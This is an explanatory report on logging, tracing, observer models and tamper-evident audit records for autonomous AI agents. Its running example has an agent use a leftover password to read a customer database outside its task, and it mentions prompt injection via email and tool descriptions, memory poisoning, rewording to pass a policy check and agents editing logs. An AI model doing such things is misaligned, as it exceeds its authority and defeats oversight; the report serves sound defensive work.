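# Monitoring and auditing autonomous AI agents: logs, traceability and observer models

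## How long-running agents work and what there is to observe

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, running them through software tools and reading the results. Monitoring and auditing an agent means recording what it does, watching for trouble while it works, and checking the record afterwards against rules. Companies have logged ordinary programs for decades, but those programs follow steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so the record of a run may be the only way to find out why a file changed. Investigators depended on such records after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

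Agents can now do a good deal of work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running scoreboard from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent itself runs for ten hours. The scores also come from benchmark tasks, and the commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents do better on benchmarks than on messy work inside AI companies.

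OpenAI's agents now complete on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI figures cited in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise. According to the same report, the agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, or more than 45 hours, which is too much for any researcher to read as it is produced.

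### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives nearly the same one for Claude Code, a competing product. In outline:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
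2. The model receives that text and generates more. Part of the new text is often a reasoning trace, which the model writes for itself before it acts.
3. The output then contains either a closing message to the user, in which case the loop ends, or a tool call: a request to run a command, query a service or change a file.
4. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, if they allow it, runs the tool.
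5. The harness adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which brings the cycle round to step 2.

Anthropic describes a small run in which a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then produces a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Nothing else stops the loop unless somebody sets a limit on round trips or spending. Even a refused tool call doesn't necessarily end it. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. Refused calls are worth recording because they show what the agent attempted next.

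The model never accesses files or databases directly. All its requests pass through step 4, so the harness is the natural place to put a recorder or a guard, but neither would cover everything from there. Bolin writes that Codex confines only the commands that go through its own shell tool, and that external tools connected by a user must enforce their own limits. A single tool call can also launch a script that performs a thousand actions, and the harness then receives only the command and the script's printed output.

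The word "turn" can mislead someone who compares logs from two vendors. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, while Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's request and the closing message. Two hundred tool calls made one after another are 200 turns by Anthropic's definition but one turn by Bolin's, so the tool call is a safer unit for comparing logs.

### The nightly-report run

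Suppose the scheduled job that produces a retailer's nightly sales report keeps failing. An engineer asks an agent to repair it, tells the agent that the job uses the reporting database, and goes home. The agent makes 200 tool calls. Each adds about 1,500 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), including the request, the reasoning before it and the result, so the run totals about 300,000 tokens. During the run, the agent starts two subagents, one to review old error messages and one to test the repaired job. It also opens a configuration file that contains a password someone left there. At call 143, it uses that password to read a customer database outside its task. By morning the report works, and the agent states in its closing message that it has made the repair.

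The length of this run matters because a model can handle only so much text at once. This limit, called the context window, covers both what the model reads and what it writes. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation, uses a window of 200,000 tokens. At 1,500 tokens a call, the nightly-report run would fill that window after about 133 calls. Compaction would start somewhat earlier, because the standing instructions also take up room and the harness acts before the limit is reached. By call 143, the model would therefore be working from a summary of how the job began.

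Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can be lost at this point, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness resends with every request. The engineer's remark about which database the job uses could be lost this way. Someone investigating call 143 can tell whether the model still had that remark only if the record includes the summary as well as the original message.

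That record is the transcript, the ordered account of one agent run, with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and messages. The transcript and the context window start out with the same contents, but compaction removes messages from the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for long runs, notes that the removed messages are recoverable only if something has stored them elsewhere. Claude Code marks each compaction in its message stream. It also lets operators attach hooks, pieces of their own code that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook that runs just before compaction can save the full transcript.

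A transcript is also much smaller than the traffic it records. Codex resends the whole history with each request, so a company that logged every request of the nightly-report run in full would store 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, or about 30 million without compaction. A transcript stores each item once and takes 300,000 tokens.

The company running an agent cannot read everything that passes between the model and the harness. In the Codex traffic that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. OpenAI's current form of compaction also returns an encrypted item, which preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The company can store these encrypted items but cannot read them. Claude Code adds its own text to the conversation, such as a note that a file has changed since the model last read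 it. A transcript with only the user's words and the model's replies would lack some of what the model was responding to.

Subagents complicate the record further. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of the job, and it has its own context window. In Claude Code it normally begins without the parent's history, and only its final response goes back to the parent. If the error-reading subagent made forty tool calls, the main transcript would show only one request and one reply. If it read the customer database, the parent's transcript might contain no trace of that. One of the usage figures in Anthropic's software also covers only the main loop, so an operator has to check a different figure for usage across all the agents. A run with subagents produces a tree of transcripts, and a reviewer needs every transcript and the links between them.

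### Why the finished work is not enough

A manager who judged the agent only by its results would not learn that it had read a database. The nightly report arrives, the closing message is true, and a colleague who checks the repaired code finds nothing wrong with it. Bolin notes that an agent's real output is often the code it changes and not the message at the end, but inspecting the code doesn't help here either, because reading a database leaves no mark on the report. The reading also can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse the edits, but it can't reverse actions on remote systems, which Anthropic says include databases.

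The steps that led to call 143 also look harmless one at a time. The agent had good reason to open the configuration file, because it contained the job's settings. The harness allowed database queries, because nobody could repair the report without them. The database accepted the login, because the password was valid. Each check worked as designed, but the retailer never decided that an agent repairing a sales report should read customer records. Permissions of this kind cover types of action, and no single check compared the action with the purpose for which the engineer had authority to act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same pattern in real runs of an internal model built to work for very long periods.

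Better engineering would have removed this opportunity. In Anthropic's hosted service, credentials stay in a vault outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and a separate program fetches them when a tool needs them. The company considered limiting what each credential could do instead, but observed that this relies on guessing what a model can't do with limited access, and that the guess gets worse as models improve. A vault protects only the passwords stored in it, though, and the retailer's was in an old file. In cases like that, the remaining defence is to notice when an agent finds or uses the password.

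### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Logging is the recording of events, with their time and details, by the harness, a tool or the database itself, without evaluating them. Monitoring is watching the agent's activity during the run, or soon enough afterwards that somebody can still act. Auditing is checking a record after the event against a stated rule.

For the nightly-report run, logging stores all 200 calls, including call 143. Monitoring raises an alarm at call 143, or perhaps 144, and stops the agent before it copies anything. An audit the following month might check every run against the rule that agents use only credentials issued to them. It would find this violation only if the log included the account the agent used to sign in.

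Claude Code's hooks can serve for the first two. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, and one that runs after the call can log the result. Auditing depends on logs, but a monitor could read the live stream and halt an agent without storing anything. An engineer who later found the job stopped couldn't tell whether the alarm was justified.

### Who reads the record

The engineer or incident responder explaining a failure needs the exact order of events and enough detail to tell one cause from another. Anthropic learned this from the first design of its hosted service, which kept the harness, the session record and the agent's working environment in one container (a self-contained software environment). If the container failed, the session was lost. When a session got stuck, engineers could look at a stream of events, but a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container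 all looked the same there. To learn more they had to open the container, which often held customers' data, so in practice they could not debug the problem. Anthropic then moved the session record to a log outside both the harness and the container, which software can only add to. A new harness can now read that log and resume from the last event.

Finding out why an agent misbehaved requires more information than finding out why it stalled. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for the inputs and outputs of every component, the reasoning traces, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the model to reproduce the incident. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant through which an email with hidden instructions could lead the model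 to reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues write that establishing why the model complied would require the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning.

An observer model is a separate model that reads an agent's actions or transcript and flags what looks wrong. It can read far more than a person can, but its context window is also limited. The nightly-report transcript, at 300,000 tokens, would overflow a 200,000-token window, so somebody has to decide how to divide or shorten it. The observer also needs the original task and the limits on it. Without them, call 143 looks like any other database query in the job. If the purpose is to stop the agent, the observer has to receive the text while the agent is still running, and preferably before the harness carries out the call.

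Outside auditors have neither built the system nor watched the run. They need the rule they are checking against, documents that explain how the system works, and some assurance that the log is complete and unaltered. They also need permission to read it, which is often the hardest to get because transcripts contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs for ordinary incident reports, with fuller logs available to investigators on request. Redaction can be a problem even when the auditor sees everything. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study of the pace of AI development for which METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. According to the article, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report, so the public had to take METR's judgement largely on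 trust.

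## What an agent log should contain and how actions are traced to their source

A log entry might record only that an agent queried a database at 23:17 and that the query succeeded. An auditor couldn't tell from this entry which database the agent read or whose password it used. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. The paper proposes measuring separately the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields recorded for each action. A log that includes every relevant action but few of the necessary fields could therefore score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second.

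### The fields of a log entry

Someone investigating the nightly-report run would want the fields below. Some belong in every log entry, while others, such as the tool definitions, need to be stored only at the start of a run and whenever they change.

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time of the action | The order of events, and which entries in other systems' logs belong with this one |
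| Run and step identifiers | Which run the action belongs to, and where in the run it came |
| Agent, and the person or job that started it | Who acted, and for whom |
| Model and exact version | Whether a model update came before the behaviour |
| Instructions in force | What the agent had to follow at that moment |
| Tool definitions | What the agent could do, and how the tools' descriptions presented it |
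| Exact arguments and results | What the agent did and what it got back |
| Permission decision, with the rule and the account | Why the harness allowed or refused the action, and whose access the agent used |
| Compaction events, with the summary | How much of the earlier conversation the model could still read |
| Subagent launches | Which work the agent handed over, and where to find that transcript |
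| Errors, retries and approvals | What the agent tried before it succeeded |

A log should include tool definitions because the model reads them. Ezell and colleagues point out that a harmless-looking tool can have hidden instructions in its description, such as an order to send private data to an attacker. If the log names the tool but omits its description, the agent will seem to have sent the data for no reason.

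Retries and approvals are just as easy to leave out. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

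A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. For rules that software can test mechanically, Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide. They prove that the outcome is always undecided if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. For instance, without account names in the log, nobody could tell whether any run complied with the retailer's rule about issued credentials, however many events the log contained. A company would do well to write its rules first and then choose log fields to suit them.

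The absence of an entry is also ambiguous. If a log shows no compaction, either none happened or the recorder missed it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might show which, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

### Spans and parent identifiers

Timestamps alone won't establish the order of events in the nightly-report run. The main agent and its two subagents can work at the same time, so their entries interleave. Clocks on different machines can also disagree, a problem that Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) raise in *Beyond Predictable Paths* for any incident report on systems that run in parallel.

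Engineers use tracing to link each action to its source. Each operation is recorded as a span, which contains a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. All the spans in one run also share a run identifier. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace any action back to the start of the run, or to find everything a subagent did after it was launched.

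The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common formats for such records, including conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span, which covers one use of an agent. The span has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ because a general model name may point to different versions over time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate span, `execute_tool`, for a single tool call.

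OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out much of what an investigator needs. An `execute_tool` span must record the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the tool's name and a call identifier. Recording the call's arguments and results is opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. The span for call 143 would therefore show the name of the database tool and how long the query took, but not the query or the rows it returned.

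The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. The repository still labelled them as in development and had no official release by 21 August. Field names also change during development. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced `gen_ai.system`. A search for the old name misses records that use the new one, so a company needs to know which version each of its tools follows.

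The generative AI fields on that page don't cover permission decisions, compaction events or the person the agent works for. A company has to add those itself and choose where to put the recorder. Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server that can log every request, but Wang notes that a gateway misses any planning or tool use that stays inside the application. Recording that work requires code in the harness.

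### Five entries from the nightly-report run

In the entries below, E-417 is the engineer, and agent-71 is an account that the retailer created for this one agent.

| Time | Span | Parent | Action | Arguments and result | Permission and account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:04:10 | a0 | none | Main agent starts a run for E-417 | Request: repair the nightly report; the job uses the reporting database. Model version, standing instructions and tool definitions attached | Account issued: agent-71 |
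| 18:47:52 | b3 | a0 | Main agent, call 30: launch a subagent | Task: find the cause in old error messages. Result: repeated connection timeouts | Allowed; account issued: agent-71-s1 |
| 18:49:05 | b9 | b3 | Subagent, its call 4: read a file | `errors.log`, 212 lines, text attached | Allowed; agent-71-s1 |
| 22:31:40 | d1 | a0 | Harness, after call 120: compaction | About 180,000 tokens replaced by a summary: "Repairing nightly report. Timeouts traced to job settings. Two files edited." | None needed |
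| 23:17:42 | e6 | a0 | Main agent, call 143: database query | `SELECT name, email FROM customers LIMIT 20`; 20 rows, text attached | Allowed under "database queries"; signed in as report_admin |

An investigator could begin with the last row. The agent signed in as report_admin, although the retailer had issued it the account agent-71. Searching the earlier results for "report_admin" leads to call 138, when the agent opened the old configuration file. The compaction entry shows that the summary left out the engineer's remark about the reporting database, so the model no longer had that remark at call 143.

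The parent identifiers let a reader trace the subagent's row back to the engineer. Span b9 leads to b3, the launch, and b3 leads to a0, which identifies the engineer. OpenTelemetry's conventions would add a span between b3 and b9 for the subagent's run as a whole.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similarly structured sample record for requests between agents. It has fields for the time, the workflow, the span and its parent, the calling agent, the agent that replied, the permissions and the outcome, but none for the text of the request or the reply. Unless the record's task identifier leads to a stored copy, an investigator would know that one agent asked another for something, but not what it asked for.

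### What to retain and which causes it separates

Even the five full entries don't establish why the agent read the customer database. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are fixed properties of the agent, such as its training, standing instructions and harness code. Contextual factors are specific to the job: the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, interpret it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues add that the term "cognitive errors" doesn't assume a human-like mind.

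They define activity logs as the inputs and outputs of every component, and they ask developers and deployers to attach timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers to these logs. The user's prompts and any outside text help to identify contextual causes, while the logs of harness components help to identify system causes. Reasoning traces and the model's actions help to identify all three kinds of cause. For call 143, the compaction entry suggests a system factor, because the harness discarded the engineer's remark. If the remark had still been in the context window and the reasoning trace never mentioned it, a cognitive error would be more likely. If the engineer had never named a database, the fault would lie with the task.

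Developers should also document each version of the system in a change log that covers training data, learning methods and harness code, so that investigators can tell whether a fault arrived with an update or was already there. This can be hard even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later suggested that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model.

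Information about tools helps mainly with contextual causes. Ezell and colleagues ask for each tool's version and errors, and for its state before, during and after the agent used it. They also ask whether the agent gained access with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created itself. An activity log doesn't always contain this information. For example, a log made up of screenshots from a web browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

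Pustozerova and colleagues extended this list in 2026 for cases where an attacker has hijacked an agent. Drawing on 23 experts, they add reads and writes to the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one run to the next. An attacker can plant a false note that the agent acts on months later, and the log of that later run alone wouldn't show the note being planted. They also ask for records of delegation, of messages between agents, and of the points where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted one. They note that the EU's logging rules don't prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

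Most public collections of incidents have had the same gap, since they code the harm and the sector but leave the agent's mechanism to prose or optional labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes fields for the mechanism mandatory and marks a field as missing when the evidence doesn't support an entry. Readers can then distinguish an agent that lacked a permission from one whose permissions are unknown.

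### From an action to the person behind it

The account names in the five entries are useful only because each agent has its own account. If all the retailer's agents signed in as "automation", the database's log would show only that name. An investigator would have to match the database entries to the harness log by time, which fails when several agents query the database in the same second. Investigators in the Hugging Face case had to deal with both a shared credential and missing timestamps.

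Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before long-running agents were common. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. They compared identifiers with watermarks, the hidden marks that show a text or image came from an AI system, and noted that identifiers can also accompany an agent's use of tools and services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed attaching identifiers to instances, such as one particular chat session, rather than to models. An instance identifier would work like an aircraft's, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about all aircraft of that type. In the nightly-report run, the main agent and both subagents may use the same model, so a model identifier might not tell them apart. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)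 also recommends identifiers fine enough to distinguish otherwise identical subagents.

An identifier for the agent doesn't show whose request it was carrying out. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a way to record both the agent and the requester in one signed token, a credential that software presents when it asks for access. The agent first obtains a token that names the engineer who made the request. It exchanges this with the company's sign-on service for a second token that keeps the engineer as the subject and adds the agent as the actor. If the agent passes work to another agent, the next exchange nests that agent's name in the token too. A database that receives the token can log the whole chain instead of treating the agent as the engineer.

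Permissions should narrow along that chain. *SARC (2026)* proposes that a subagent's authority be the intersection of all the permissions above it. Suppose the engineer may use the reporting database, the customer database and the error logs, but gives the main agent only the reporting database and the error logs. If somebody then mistakenly configures a subagent to use the customer database and the error logs, the intersection rule leaves it with only the error logs. *SARC* also proposes that each log entry state who planned the action, who executed it, with which tool and authority, and which constraints the system checked. These measures would not have prevented call 143, because the old password gave access from outside the chain, but they would make the call easy to find, because the account in the log entry belonged to nobody in the chain.

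There is disagreement over how far these chains can be trusted. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, works well for a single step of delegation but loses the link to the original authorisation when agents delegate to further agents. The nested tokens largely solve this problem within one company, provided that every exchange goes through the same sign-on service and every request passes through the gateway. However, they record who was in the chain, not what the person at the top had approved. One proposal in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation.

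Few companies seem to have even a basic chain linking an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls in which every program had a valid identity but nobody can connect the final action to a task that a person authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure is self-reported, and the paper treats it as indicative only if the sample was representative.

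### When a request enters another company's system

Suppose the retailer's agent asks a software supplier's agent to test a database connection. The retailer's log contains the request and the reply. The supplier's agent may start subagents and call tools, but the spans for that work are in the supplier's log under the supplier's identifiers. The retailer can't see what instructions those agents had or which of them did the work. The supplier may see only the retailer's account and not the engineer.

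The two companies can pass a run identifier along with the request. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry's conventions provide for this in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The method works only if both companies record the identifier. *AI Identity* considers a chain through three organisations and finds that no standard makes their logs consistent, or even compatible in format. Account names can also clash, since agent-71 means something only inside one company and the supplier could have an agent-71 too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates such local identifiers from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet, and suggests mapping one to the other.

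*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, notes that global identifiers need cryptographic protection against forgery. It leaves open when an identifier should reveal the user and how to stop attackers from using identifiers to target particular agents and their owners.

Sometimes an agent turns up with no identifier at all. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace it through the company that supplies its model:

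1. The investigator prepares a large set of unusual markers, secretly picks some at random, and hides them in content that the agent will read.
2. The investigator notes the time τ at which the agent reads that content, and chooses a margin δ to allow for delays and clock differences.
3. Each participating vendor searches its own logs for those markers between τ − δ and τ + δ.
4. A match gives the vendor a short list of sessions to review, out of millions running at once.

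The method needs the vendors' cooperation and logs that contain the text the agent read. A vendor that has agreed not to store a customer's text would have nothing to search.

### The privacy objection

A log with all the fields described so far would itself be a security risk. The result of call 138 contains the old password, and the result of call 143 contains twenty customers' names and email addresses. Anyone who can read the log can read both, including engineers who aren't allowed to open the customer database. The log also records every request the engineer typed and the time, which a manager could use to judge how staff work. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks from incident records and about attacks on the reporting systems themselves.

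By default, OpenTelemetry stores only metadata: the times, identifiers, tool names and errors, without the text. This keeps storage costs low and exposes little. If the retailer adds account names, an investigator could still notice that call 143 used the wrong account. But nobody could tell which customers' details the agent had read, so the retailer wouldn't know whom to warn. The log would also contain no evidence of a cognitive error or a hidden instruction.

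Redaction removes the sensitive parts of the text before storage and keeps the rest. If the software blanks out every password, an investigator can't confirm that the one used at call 143 came from the file opened at call 138. Replacing each secret with a consistent label solves this, because the same label appears in both places. Other errors are harder to avoid. The software can only remove secrets it recognises, so it may miss a password in an oddly formatted file. It may also permanently delete a private email that contained the hidden instruction behind the incident.

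A company can instead store the full text separately, with tighter access, and put only a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern. This keeps the evidence, but investigators have to wait for permission to see it, and outside investigators may not get it. A span can also refer to text that somebody has already deleted. Before the move to the new repository, OpenTelemetry's page still listed a common format for these references as future work. Employees benefit less than customers do, since the company still holds a full record of the employees' work.

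Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep the logged text for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation, or set a longer period from the outset for agents with risky tasks such as financial decisions. In 2025 they cited Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Some vendors also offer approved customers agreements under which the vendor stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that such agreements can prevent a full investigation, and suggest strict conditions on who qualifies.

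For an agent that can reach sensitive systems, separate storage loses the least evidence. Passwords are an exception. A company can replace them with consistent labels without losing much evidence, because an investigator needs to know whether two passwords were the same but almost never what they were.

### Why replaying a run rarely reproduces it

If the log doesn't make the cause clear, an investigator may want to rerun the agent. This requires the inputs, the model version, the original harness code and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A random seed, the number that initializes those random choices, also helps, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

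A small chance of a different choice at each call adds up over a long run. If the agent had a 99% chance of making the same choice at each call as it did the first time, it would have about a 24% chance (0.99^143) of repeating all of the first 143 calls. A single early difference, such as reading the files in another order, can lead the agent to a different repair that never involves the old configuration file.

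The agent's environment also changes: the job now works, the error logs have grown, and someone has probably removed the password. An investigator can avoid some of these differences by giving the agent the recorded results instead of live ones, but the log has no results for requests the agent didn't make the first time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that an agent's memory and the document stores it searches can also change, so its behaviour may not recur even when investigators have preserved the available evidence.

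Restarting the agent many times from a point shortly before the event is usually more informative than one full replay. An investigator could restore the stored summary and the calls that followed it, start the agent at call 138, and count how often it reads the customer database, then put the engineer's remark back into the summary and count again. If the agent read the database in 30 of 100 attempts without the remark and in 2 of 100 with it, losing the remark very likely contributed. The rebuilt system may still differ from the original, and *AI Forensics* says investigators need principled ways to state how much confidence such a test deserves.

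## Keeping logs complete and protected from alteration

An investigator who restarts an agent from a stored summary cannot rely on the result if someone, possibly the agent itself, has edited the summary. Most logs are files, and an agent that can run commands can usually change files.

### Who writes the log, and where

At least four programs could record call 143, in which the retailer's agent read the customer database. They differ in what they can observe and in how easily the agent could change their records.

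| Where the log is | What it can record of call 143 | What the agent would need to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own container | The command that ran there | Ordinary write access, which it usually has |
| The harness | The request, and the result that came back | A way out of the container, or a log file within reach of its tools |
| The network | The connection to the database, and the query if the proxy can decrypt it | Control of the proxy, or a route around it |
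| The database | The query it received, and the account | Administrator rights on the database |

The harness is the usual choice and normally runs outside the container, but its log still depends on what the container returns. If an agent can interfere with a result on its way back, the harness will store a false result in a file the agent never touched. The database's log doesn't have this weakness, but it contains none of the agent's reasoning. In the retailer's case, someone should also check whether report_admin, the account the agent used, has permission to delete database logs.

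Most agent software relies on the harness alone to record what the agent does. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, which software can add to but not edit.

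Logs can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For one of the models Dai and colleagues tested, the logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing replies, with no sign of a gap.

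### Hash chains

A company can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, a small change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a value. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

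Here e(i) is entry number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose somebody changes the entry for call 143 so that the agent seems to have queried the right database. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original entry | Entry after the change | Stored h(i) | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 142: read job settings | Unchanged | 5b1e | 5b1e |
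| 2 | Call 143: query customer database | Call 143: query reporting database | c704 | 91fa |
| 3 | Call 144: run the job | Unchanged | 2e8d | b36c |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at the second entry. The intruder could replace c704 with 91fa, but then the third entry wouldn't match, because its hash depends on the second entry's hash. To hide the change, the intruder has to replace every hash from the second entry to the end of the log.

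Anyone with write access to a whole hash-chained log can easily alter an entry and recompute the hashes that follow, because the formula contains no secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a hash chain for recording decisions about agents' permissions, kept on a different machine from the agent. It acknowledges that a sufficiently privileged intruder could rewrite the entire table, so its design lets operators copy the latest hash to storage elsewhere. A rewritten chain would not match that copy.

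Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain without such a copy. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last event, because in their design each event stores the hash of the one before and nothing comes after the last. It also revealed none of the forks, in which an operator shows different versions of a log to different people, because each version is valid on its own.

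A chain can still let a company delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, each hash covers a digest (a hash) of the content rather than the stored content itself. The retailer could therefore erase the twenty customers' details from call 143 and still verify the chain.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove to an outsider that a log contains a particular entry. To show that call 143 leads to the latest hash, the retailer would have to give the auditor every later entry, possibly a million that the auditor has no reason to read.

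A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For four entries A, B, C and D:

root = H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )

To prove that C is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor C, H(D), and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, joins the result with H(D) and hashes again, then does the same with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the result with the root. The proof for one of four entries therefore contains two hashes in addition to the entry. Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry among 1,048,576 (2^20) contains 20 hashes, and the auditor reads none of the other entries.

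Public logs of website certificates have used this structure for years. *Right to History* (2026), which applies it to agents' actions, cites an earlier demonstration in which a log of 80 million events needed about 3 kilobytes of proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two methods by putting every 100 events into a tree and chaining each tree's root to the one before. This detected the changes to the last event that the simple chain had missed. They also encrypt each event under its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

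### Signatures and outside witnesses

With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key signs the latest hash or root, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't sign the altered log's hash. Signing doesn't protect against the company itself, or against an intruder who has taken over the machine where the key is stored.

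That requires an outside witness to hold a dated copy of the hash. The witness could be a timestamping service, a public log, another company or a blockchain, and none of them needs access to the agent's log. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes sealing the complete record of an agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain and argue that this suits disputes between companies that never agreed on a witness. They accept that a hash chain on storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides have already chosen an auditor. They did not test these alternatives. The retailer would have little reason to use a blockchain for its own nightly job.

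The protection starts only when the witness receives the hash. If an agent produces one event a second and the company sends a root hash every 100 events, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to alter the newest events. Once the intruder controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust the entries that follow.

The overhead is small. In tests on artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for the full system, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At those rates, logging the 200 calls of the nightly-report run would take about 10 milliseconds and 100 kilobytes. Preparing and signing each batch for the blockchain took roughly another 30 milliseconds. The test events were short, so the full text of real calls would take far more space with or without the protection. Publishing the roots for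 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the prices the paper assumes.

### Checking a log against a second record

All these methods can prove that nobody has changed an entry since a witness received its hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded everything that happened. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a coding harness a hash chain over its own record and then making it record events falsely. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

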